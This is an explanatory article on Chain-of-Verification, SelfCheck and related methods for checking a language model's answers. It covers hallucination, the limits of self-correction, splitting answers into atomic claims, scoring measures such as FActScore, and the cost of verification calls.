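# Chain-of-Verification and SelfCheck: checking a language model's answer claim by claim and step by step

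## Why a model's answer is checked in pieces

Chain-of-Verification and SelfCheck are methods for finding errors in the output of a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In both, the model that wrote an answer can also check it, without a search engine or a human expert. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method, for statements of fact. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) introduced the second, for step-by-step reasoning, and tested it on mathematics problems. Both methods check the model's first answer, the draft, one piece at a time because checking it whole had worked badly.

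### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why models hallucinate. The first is that a model starts by learning the statistical patterns of text, and some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be predicted from their name or career. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this first stage of training. The second reason is grading. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give one point for a right answer and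 nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models for such scores reward guessing. It is less clear whether later training on human feedback helps. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on hallucination as still under debate.

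One result in the same analysis bears directly on self-checking. Kalai and colleagues turn a model into a classifier of statements by treating those to which it assigns high probability as valid and the rest as errors. They then prove a lower bound, which in simplified form is:

error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when classifying

A model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones must also produce invalid ones. But a model may also write errors that it could recognise as errors, and a self-check can catch only these.

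Hallucination is worst for rarely mentioned facts, and Dhuliawala and colleagues add that long answers can make it worse. Each new sentence builds on text the model has already written, including any mistakes.

### Chains of thought and majority votes

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples, which the model imitates without further training.

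The content of those examples can change the model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria had after it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when its example gave only a final answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Such a series of intermediate steps is called a chain of thought. The instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to produce one without any examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

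When a model writes out its steps, a checker can inspect each one. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning with wrong answers and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a minor fault such as an arithmetic mistake or one missing step. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 40% of ten-step solutions will contain at least one.

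A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In an example from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 was asked how much more likely a six-sided die is to roll above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct working is 50% − 25% = 25%. GPT-3.5 gave the two probabilities as 1/3 and 1/12, which are both wrong, but their difference is also 25%.

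The simplest way to guard against a bad chain of reasoning is to generate several. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in the word choice, and took the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

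Voting can succeed even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. The right answer still wins the vote if the right answers all agree and the wrong ones are spread over many values. By the same reasoning, voting fails if 40% of the samples share one wrong value, and drawing more samples makes that failure more certain. Voting also requires short final answers that a program can count, which a biography doesn't have, and it doesn't show which step or sentence was wrong.

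### How to score a check

Four measures recur in the research on these methods.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the given items that are right | A model names five politicians born in Boston, and four of them were: 80% |
| Recall | Share of the items wanted that the model gives | The full list has eight names, and the model gives four of them: 50% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of wrong items that the check passes | A check passes 48 of 50 flawed solutions: 96% |
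| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random right item scores above a random wrong one | The right item scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs: 80% |

A model can raise its precision by deleting every doubtful item, but this lowers its recall if any of those items are correct. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 62% for the Boston list.

When a check returns a score and the user sets the pass mark, the check can be measured with a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A higher mark lets through fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. The curve plots the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, for every possible mark. The area under the curve is 100% if the check separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 50% if it does no better than chance. A useless check can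 still have high accuracy. If 90% of answers are right, a check that passes everything is 90% accurate, even though its false acceptance rate is 100% and the area under its curve is 50%.

### Asking a model whether it is right

In 2023, the obvious way to check a draft, asking the model if it was correct, barely worked. Ling and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge whole solutions, 50 valid and 50 flawed from each of six sets of problems. Without examples in the prompt, the model recognised at least 96% of the valid solutions but caught only 2% to 6% of the flawed ones. Adding two worked examples made little difference, except on questions about dates, where it caught 26% of the flawed solutions.

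Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens when the model may also change its answer. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer when prompted, and then answered again, all without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy had fallen from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

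Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced several of these to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. They also objected to comparisons that ignored how many responses each method used. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

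Neither model's judgement reliably matched the quality of the work, but one approved almost everything while the other kept abandoning good answers. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this difference. Ling and colleagues asked whether the reasoning was correct. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues used an instruction from earlier work, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems. Wording doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because GPT-4-Turbo also lost accuracy under a prompt that allowed for the answer being right or wrong.

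Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models have more trouble finding mistakes than correcting them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought, marked the first mistake in each flawed one, and asked five models to find it. The best, GPT-4, succeeded 52.9% of the time, on tasks where human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly. Once told where the mistake was, the models could usually correct the solution. Checking one small piece at a time shortens the search for the mistake. Ling and colleagues suspected that most of a long solution is irrelevant to any given step and distracts the model. They found verification much more reliable when the prompt contained only one step and the premises it needed.

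These results are for models from 2023, and newer ones do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models and found that a second look at their answers helped on average on every benchmark. The gain was largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test, where a second look removed about two thirds of the errors and spoiled a right answer in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder questions with less checkable answers, it could still do more harm than good. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. A half-remembered birthday seems closer to these harder questions, because there is no constraint to test the answer against.

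*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a further difficulty, a "blind spot" in which models correct an error that comes from outside but leave the same error in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong claim identical to the last character and changed only the label for its source. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but did so in 87% of 30 trials when the claim appeared as an entry in a memory file. The experiment measured explicit rejection, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. Still, the result is a reason to hide the draft, or at least who wrote it, from the checker.

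### Two responses, and three similar names

Chain-of-Verification has a model check the facts in its draft by answering short questions about them. Suppose the draft says the Mexican-American War lasted from 1846 to 1848. The model writes a question asking when the war started and ended, answers it in a new prompt that leaves out the draft, and revises the draft if the two disagree. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tend to answer such questions more accurately than they state the same facts within a long text.

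SelfCheck checks a solution by having the model redo each step. The model receives the step's aim and the premises it relies on, works out its own version without seeing the original, and then compares the two. Miao and colleagues chose this design because models are trained far more on writing solutions than on judging them, and because they hoped a fresh attempt would repeat fewer of the original mistakes.

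SelfCheck is easy to confuse with two other systems from the same year. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the idea of the majority vote to free text. It has the model answer the same request many times and compares each sentence of the original with the new versions, on the theory that what the model knows will recur and what it invents will vary. Its results need careful reading because Manakul and colleagues report the area under a precision-recall curve. On that measure, random guessing would score the share of sentences that are of the kind sought, which in their data was 73% for false sentences and 27% for true ones. Self-Checker (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) is a fact-checking pipeline that, despite its name, relies on outside sources. It extracts simple claims from a text, searches the web or an encyclopaedia for evidence, and labels the claims as supported or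 refuted.

### Factual and causal claims

All of these methods break an answer into parts, and some kinds of statement are easier to check that way than others. A factual claim, such as "the war began in 1846", states what happened, when, where or to whom. One short question can test it, and a wrong year plainly contradicts the right one. A causal claim, such as "the annexation led to the war", states that one thing brought about, prevented or enabled another. It can be false even if both events happened and their dates are correct. On a common understanding of causation, it also implies that war would have been less likely if the United States had not annexed Texas.

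An example from Dhuliawala and colleagues is a borderline case. In their draft, the war "followed in the wake of" the annexation of Texas in 1845, which could mean that it came after the annexation or that it resulted from it. Their verification question for this statement is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is a year.

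## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A system that checks a long answer must first find the claims in it, because a single question, such as one about the dates of a war, tests only one claim. Most such systems work in four stages. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims (decomposition) and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone (decontextualisation). A verifier, usually also a language model, judges each claim, often using documents from a search (verification). A program then combines the judgements into a score or verdict on the whole answer (aggregation).

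### A biography, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this biography: "Robert Koch was a German physician and microbiologist. In 1882 he discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and in 1905 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics." Koch's prize was in Physiology or Medicine, not Physics.

| Atomic claim | Rewritten to stand alone | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Koch was German | (no change) | Yes |
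| Robert Koch was a physician | (no change) | Yes |
| Robert Koch was a microbiologist | (no change) | Yes |
| He discovered the bacterium | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Yes |
| He discovered it in 1882 | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 | Yes |
| He won the Nobel Prize in Physics | Robert Koch won the Nobel Prize in Physics | No |
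| He won it in 1905 | Robert Koch won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 | No |

Five of the seven claims are right, which gives a score of 71%. A check of whole sentences would pass the first and fail the second, even though most of the second is correct. The score also depends on how the claims are rewritten. If the last claim became "Robert Koch won a Nobel Prize in 1905", it would be true and the score would rise to 86%.

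This way of scoring comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For an answer y and a trusted source C, the score is:

f(y) = number of atomic claims in y that C supports ÷ number of atomic claims in y

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in an answer that a chosen source supports, averaged over all the prompts the model answers. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

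FActScore measures precision but not recall, so it doesn't penalise omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that makes accurate claims but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaces the fixed source with Google Search, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes. This lets it check recent events and subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly, but the results can change from day to day. SAFE also measures recall. The user makes a judgement about how many claims to aim for, K, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 100%. With K = 10, the Koch biography has a recall of 50% and an F1 of 59%.

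The change of source may matter less than it seems. *FactAlign* (2024) reports switching from Google back to Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. Even with similar counts, though, the two versions may have rejected different claims.

### How splitting goes wrong

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a verifier judged a whole text correctly but misjudged it after a model had split it. They sorted the splitting errors into four categories.

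| Error | Text | Result of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of context | Other countries proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine | "Other countries have proved something" |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis | "The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch" |
| Over-decomposition | A chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter jet | "I am an AI language model", among many other pieces |
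| Alteration of meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund | Four statements that they did not |

The last error is the most dangerous of these examples because all four pieces are true even though the original text is false. Splitting can also leave out the link between two events, such as the claim that one caused the other.

Splitting a statement into claims can easily drop its conditions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, not counting its overseas departments. If a splitter extracts only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a verifier may reject it because a source gives a figure for another year or includes the overseas departments. Keeping all the conditions in one claim avoids this, but then a single wrong year makes the whole claim false.

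Trivial and duplicated claims also distort the score. If a splitter added "Robert Koch was a person", "1882 is a year" and "physics is a science" to the Koch biography, its score would rise from 71% to 80%, even though the text hadn't changed. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) rated the output of several splitters by hand, without knowing which splitter had produced it. The claims from FActScore's method covered the text well, but almost every set contained overlapping claims, and some were as obvious as the statement that a date is a date.

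Errors also build up over many claims, as they do over the steps of a solution. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's method produced about 23 claims per text, while their own produced about 8. If a verifier makes independent errors on 5% of claims, and a text passes only if all its claims do, a fully correct text passes 66% of the time with 8 claims but only 31% of the time with 23. Averaging the judgements makes the verdict less sensitive to individual errors, but one false claim among 23 then barely lowers the score.

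### Does splitting help?

Findings differ on whether splitting makes fact-checking more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested three splitting methods with verifiers of different strengths and compared them with checking the text whole. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

On single sentences from Wikipedia, FActScore's method raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a stronger verifier's, MiniCheck's, from 80.0% to 71.1%. The other two methods also made MiniCheck worse. On ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, FActScore's method lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. VeriScore, which extracts only claims a source could confirm or refute, raised it from 65.3% to 67.3%.

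Some of the apparent gains are doubtful. On the same ChatGPT answers, FActScore's method raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1% to 67.5%, but balanced accuracy hardly changed. The verifier had become more lenient. It passed 81% of the supported answers instead of 38%, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly accepted about 68% of the unsupported ones instead of about 25%, which makes it worse at catching hallucinations.

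Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but splitting adds errors of its own, and each extra claim requires another search that may return irrelevant documents. In words, their model is:

accuracy on the whole text = A(whole) × (1 − search error)

accuracy after splitting = A(pieces) × (1 − splitting error) × (1 − accumulated search error)

Here A is the accuracy the verifier would have without these errors. Suppose one search removes 5% of this accuracy, while splitting and repeated searches together remove 15%. Splitting then raises the accuracy of a weak verifier that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces from 57% to 68%, but lowers that of a strong verifier that is right about 88% of whole texts and 92% of pieces from about 84% to 78%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so the formula explains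 the pattern but can't predict when splitting will improve accuracy.

They did test its main implication, that longer texts should benefit more. They built 3,000 texts by combining one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat's answers, and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 94% with no splitting to 85% with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 62% with no splitting to 73% with six pieces, then fell back to 62% with nine. At every length, the best number of pieces was no greater than the number of sentences. Splitting into atomic claims produces many more pieces than that, since Min and colleagues counted 4.4 atomic claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies.

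Another experiment is less convincing. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia sentences by adding the sentences that came before them. Splitting the longer text into claims then beat checking it whole, but by at most one percentage point of balanced accuracy, and every method scored below 57%. The researchers also kept the original labels, even though the added sentences might have contained unsupported claims.

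Better splitting can reduce the loss. When GPT-4o used the list of error categories to revise the claims from FActScore's method, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, only slightly above the 65.3% it reached without splitting.

### Evidence for each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, propose another reason for the conflicting results. Many systems split the claim but not the evidence, so the verifier has to search the same documents for every piece. Akhter and colleagues suspected that splitting helps only if each piece comes with its own evidence and a reliable label for whether it is true.

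The test used 399 complex rumours about breaking news from Twitter, split into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted it. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original rumours. When given each whole rumour with all the evidence, it had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 on true rumours and its F1 on false ones) of 56.4%. The table gives its macro-F1 when it also received the smaller claims.

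| Labels on the smaller claims | All evidence repeated for each | Matching evidence for each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from annotators | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 59.6% |
| None | 58.1% | 54.9% |

Splitting clearly helped only when the model had both evidence matched to each claim and correct labels. With matched evidence but no labels, it did slightly worse than without splitting. Predicted labels made results much worse when the model saw all the evidence every time, and did much less harm when the evidence was matched, although those results varied from run to run.

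The best result depends on help that a working system wouldn't have. People selected the matching evidence, and correct labels on the parts of a rumour make it much easier to judge whether the whole is true. In a more realistic test on MMM-Fact, a large fact-checking collection, the model received the smaller claims without labels and with all the evidence repeated. Its macro-F1 fell from 75.5% to 68.8%. On a smaller set of claims about COVID-19, the same setup made no significant difference.

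Akhter and colleagues also argue that a system should label a smaller claim "unverified" when in doubt, because a confident mistake does more harm to the final verdict. Their evidence is weak. With matching evidence, labels from a more cautious model gave a macro-F1 of 58.4%, no better than the 59.6% from Qwen3-14B's own labels, and the cautious model's results varied even more between runs.

### Faithful claims that still fail

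Recent models split text very well, so careless splitting probably doesn't explain failures like these. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash split answers about people, science and geography, and checked 410 of the resulting claims by hand. Of these, 409 (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, though 13 of the faithful claims (3.2%) were not self-contained. The model missed only three claims. The check covered just 15 answers, but it suggests that distortion is now rare.

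A claim is faithful here if it matches the answer, even if it is false. Splitting a sentence into faithful claims can make it harder to check. For example, one sentence listed five professions for Katherine Ryan, and one of the claims taken from it was "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If a system turns this claim into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", a model may correctly reply that she is a comedian, which doesn't match the claim. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives away the expected answer. Asking for all her professions would have been better, because that question has one correct answer.

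Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had the model answer it several times, and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. On biographies written by five models, this method's area under the ROC curve was only 62% to 65%. Comparing the same claims with several newly generated versions of the whole biography gave 72% to 79%.

A good list of claims is also of little use if the verifier lacks the facts to check them. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT atomic claims from its own biographies and asked whether each was true or false. Without any source, it estimated that 90.1% were true, although human annotators had found only 58.3% supported. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65.1%. ChatGPT is an old model and newer ones have more factual knowledge, but splitting alone did not stop it from accepting many of its own unsupported claims.

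### Splitters that keep the context

One way to address these problems is to train the splitter to suit the verifier that will use its claims. Magomere and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each sentence, the model finds the part that can be verified, rewrites that part to stand alone, lists any relationships such as cause or time order, and then writes the claims. They first trained it on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct formatting, claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and claims that met a quality checklist.

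With the trained splitter, the verifier averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8% across six tests, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's method and 65.5% for FActScore's. The same small model reached 69.2% with the four-step prompt but no training, and a model 50 times larger reached 71.1%. When the checklist was dropped from the rewards, leaving only formatting and the verifier's verdict, the model learned to write fewer, coarser claims and did worse on an unfamiliar set of questions than it had before training. The trained splitter did not lead on the two sets of complete chatbot answers, which most resemble the drafts a self-checking model has to check. The main comparison was between splitters, so it doesn't show whether the verifier would have done better on unsplit text.

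TriQua instead stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France, is located in, Europe", and attaches any conditions as qualifiers. For the statement about France's population, the core is "France, has population of, 64.5 million", with one qualifier for the year and another for the missing overseas departments. The verifier receives all three parts together but can mark any of them as wrong. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores two out of three instead of zero.

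TriQua also counts repeated parts only once. For example, if a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies with the club Corinthians, TriQua may extract one claim for each trophy, both with the qualifier that he played for Corinthians. The two claims have four parts, but the qualifier appears twice, so TriQua divides by three.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies. The average difference was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on which model did the splitting and checking. VeriScore's was slightly larger with every model, at 8.7 to 9.0 points. They also tested TriQua on short claims with the evidence already supplied, where it reached an F1 of 85.9% with one large model and 83.5% with a smaller one. Both models did better when they judged the claims whole, at 86.2% and 87.6%. TriQua tended to be too strict, because one rejected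 part was enough to reject the entire claim. Splitting may also help with finding evidence, since a narrow claim may make a better search query than a long one, but this test couldn't measure that because the evidence was supplied.

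## How Chain-of-Verification works

In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, turns the claims in its draft into questions, answers them, and then revises the draft. The method therefore needs no separate tool to split the draft into claims or verify them. Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, a 2023 Meta model not trained to follow instructions, so they put a few worked examples in each prompt. They expect that a model that follows instructions well could plan its questions without examples.

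### From draft to revision

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for politicians born in New York. The first prompt contains only the request and the worked examples. The model's draft starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Clinton and Bloomberg weren't born in New York, but ChatGPT named both in a real test and again when the researchers reworded the request.

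The planning prompt contains the request and the draft, which the model uses to write questions that could expose mistakes, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the biography tests, the worked examples paired each fact with one question, so the model picked out the facts and wrote the questions in a single pass.

The model then answers the questions, giving Chicago as Clinton's birthplace, Queens as Trump's and Boston as Bloomberg's. It answers from what it learned in training, although a search engine could supply the answers instead.

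The revision prompt contains the draft, the questions and their answers, and the model writes a new version. The new list starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

For biographies, the revision prompt introduces the verification answers with the words "From another source", although they come from the same model. It presents the draft as a passage to correct, without identifying it as the model's own work. This may help the model fix its mistakes, since models seem more likely to correct a claim that doesn't look like their own.

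The model learns from the worked examples to keep what the draft and the verification answers agree on, but it can't learn from them which of the two is right when they disagree. If the draft is right and a verification answer is wrong, the revision may remove a true statement.

### Four ways to answer the questions

A model tends to repeat a hallucination that is already in its prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four variants, which differ mainly in how much the model can read while answering the questions. In the table, a call is one prompt and the model's reply, and n is the number of questions.

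| Variant | What the answering prompt contains, besides worked examples | Calls | Calls if n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and any earlier answers | 3 | 3 |
| Two-step | The questions and any earlier answers | 4 | 4 |
| Factored | One question | n + 3 | 13 |
| Factor+revise | One question, with a separate cross-check afterwards | 2n + 3 | 23 |

In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers them in the same reply. The draft is in the prompt, so the model can copy an error from it, such as a wrong birthplace. The two-step variant prevents this by having the model answer the questions in a new prompt without the draft. But the model still answers all the questions together, so a mistake in one answer can influence the next.

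Factored answering also removes this second influence. A program splits the list of questions and sends each one to the model in its own prompt. Because the model receives nothing else about the draft, each question has to make sense alone. For example, the question has to be "When did Robert Koch win the Nobel Prize?" rather than "When did he win it?" Factored answering can also handle more questions, since they don't have to fit into one prompt.

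In these three variants, the model has to detect any disagreements while it writes the revision. Factor+revise adds a separate cross-check prompt for each question. The prompt contains one fact from the draft, the question and the answer, and the model labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. Suppose the fact from the draft is that Koch won the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the verification answer is that he won that year's prize in Physiology or Medicine. The fact is partially consistent, and the model should keep the year and drop "Physics". The final prompt includes the cross-check results. Factor+revise scored best on biographies, the only task on which Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it.

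Comparing a claim with its verification answer can go wrong even when that answer is good. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) checked 40 claims about a short animated film. One model described the relevant frame without seeing the claim, and a small language model then judged whether the description supported the claim. The judge accepted all 40 claims with a lenient prompt but rejected all 40 with a stricter one, in one case because the claim mentioned a squirrel and the description mentioned a "squirrel character".

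A small classifier trained to tell whether one text follows from another did much better. It flagged none of the 19 claims that answered ordinary questions about the film, and 11 of the 14 that answered questions with a false premise, such as what a dragon does in a film without dragons. The other three were true. The study used only one film and such small models that it can't show how often a larger model would misjudge a comparison, but it does show that the wording of a cross-check prompt can determine the result.

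### The cost in calls and time

In most variants, the draft, the plan and the revision each take one model call. The joint variant writes the plan and the answers in a single call, for a total of three. Factored answering adds one call per question, and factor+revise adds a second call per question for the cross-check.

The wait doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of calls, because the answering calls don't depend on each other and can all run at once. The cross-checks can also run at once, since each needs only one of the answers. With enough computing capacity, the factored variant takes four rounds and factor+revise takes five, however many questions there are. The joint variant takes three rounds, but in the second round the model has to write all its questions and answers in sequence.

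Long drafts need more calls. The biographies were too long for the planning and revision prompts, which also had to hold the worked examples, so Dhuliawala and colleagues split them into passages, such as single sentences. With n questions and p passages, planning and revision take p calls each, and the factored variant needs n + 2p + 1 calls in total. A draft with 5 passages and 20 questions would take 31 calls. The planning calls can run in parallel, and so can the revisions.

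### Open questions and yes/no questions

A verification question can include the claim ("Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?") or ask for the fact ("Where was Hillary Clinton born?"). Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two forms on 55 requests for lists based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films or orchids that grow only in Vietnam. They also tried a fixed template that asked whether each item answered the original request. The table gives the precision of the revised lists.

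| Verification questions | Joint answering | Factored answering |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, from the template | 13% | 16% |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 15% | 19% |
| Open, written by the model | 15% | 22% |

With factored answering, precision rose by three percentage points when the model wrote its own yes/no questions instead of using the template, and by another three when the questions were open. With joint answering, the open form made no difference, probably because the prompt includes the draft, which shows the expected answer however the question is worded. These differences are small for a test with 55 requests, and Dhuliawala and colleagues give no margins of error.

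Examples from ChatGPT suggest that yes/no questions do worse because the model can agree with a false claim in the question. ChatGPT correctly gave the birthday of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, as 29 July 1957, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July, it answered yes. It also correctly gave John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace as Washington, D.C. When asked if he was born in Boston, it answered yes, then named the Washington hospital where he was born in the same reply.

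Kumar found the same problem with images. When given a frame and a claim and asked to reply yes or no, a small vision model accepted all 40 claims, including one that the car in the film is blue, although the frame showed no car.

Models don't always lean towards agreement, though. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, once as a choice between two labels ("valid" or "void") and once in yes/no form ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, the yes/no form made every model choose the negative option more often, with GPT-4o's share of negative answers rising from 37% to 63%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. In German and Polish, Braun found no clear pattern.

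A yes/no question can lead a model to accept hallucinations if it leans towards "yes", or to reject true claims if it leans towards "no". An open question gives the model no claim to accept or reject, but it still needs to have a single correct answer.

### Why 17% and 70% are not comparable

Dhuliawala and colleagues found that Llama 65B was more accurate when it answered short questions than when it wrote a list. Only about 17% of the names were correct when it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate verification questions about those names.

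The 17% and 70% figures measure different tasks, so they don't show that checking raised accuracy from one to the other. To write the list, the model has to start from a city and find politicians born there, and it can easily produce a famous one from somewhere else. The question contains the name, and the model only has to supply a birthplace. A correct answer can also show that a name doesn't belong on the list, as with Clinton and Chicago.

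The figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the questions could expose. Suppose the lists contain 100 names, 17 right and 83 wrong, and the model answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly. At most 17 of those correct answers are about right names, so at least 53 are about wrong ones. The model therefore gives the true birthplace for 53 to 70 of the 83 wrong names, or 64% to 84% of them.

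Some of the remaining wrong names would also fail the check. If the model answers that Clinton was born in Detroit, the answer is false but still contradicts New York. An error survives the comparison only if the model's answer agrees with the draft. But a name that belongs on the list will fail the check if the model's answer places the birth in any other city.

### A question about the wrong event

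Dhuliawala and colleagues explain the cross-check with an example that contains a mistake. The draft says that the Mexican-American War "followed in the wake of the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas". The verification question is "When did Texas secede from Mexico?", and the answer is 1836. They say the cross-check should detect an inconsistency, but the two dates don't conflict, because secession and annexation were separate events.

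Texas declared its independence from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845. These are separate events, and both dates are right. An archived version of the Wikipedia article *Mexican–American War* has almost the same sentence as the draft and mentions the Texas Revolution of 1836 alongside it.

If the cross-check worked as described, it would raise a false alarm, and the revision might delete a true statement or change it to say that the United States annexed Texas in 1836. Hiding the draft doesn't prevent this, because the model answered the question correctly. The error comes from the planning step, which produced a question about the secession instead of the annexation. "When did the United States annex Texas?" would have tested the date. Neither question tests whether the annexation was connected to the war.

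The Texas example only illustrates the method, but a study in materials science measured the same kind of false alarm. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with a database of band gaps. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The check flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 (92%) were correct experimental values. The database held values calculated by a standard method, which gives results 1 to 2 electronvolts lower than experiments do. As with Texas, the check compared two correct figures for different things. Polat and colleagues also tried Chain-of-Verification, which did not reduce the errors of the four recent models they tested.

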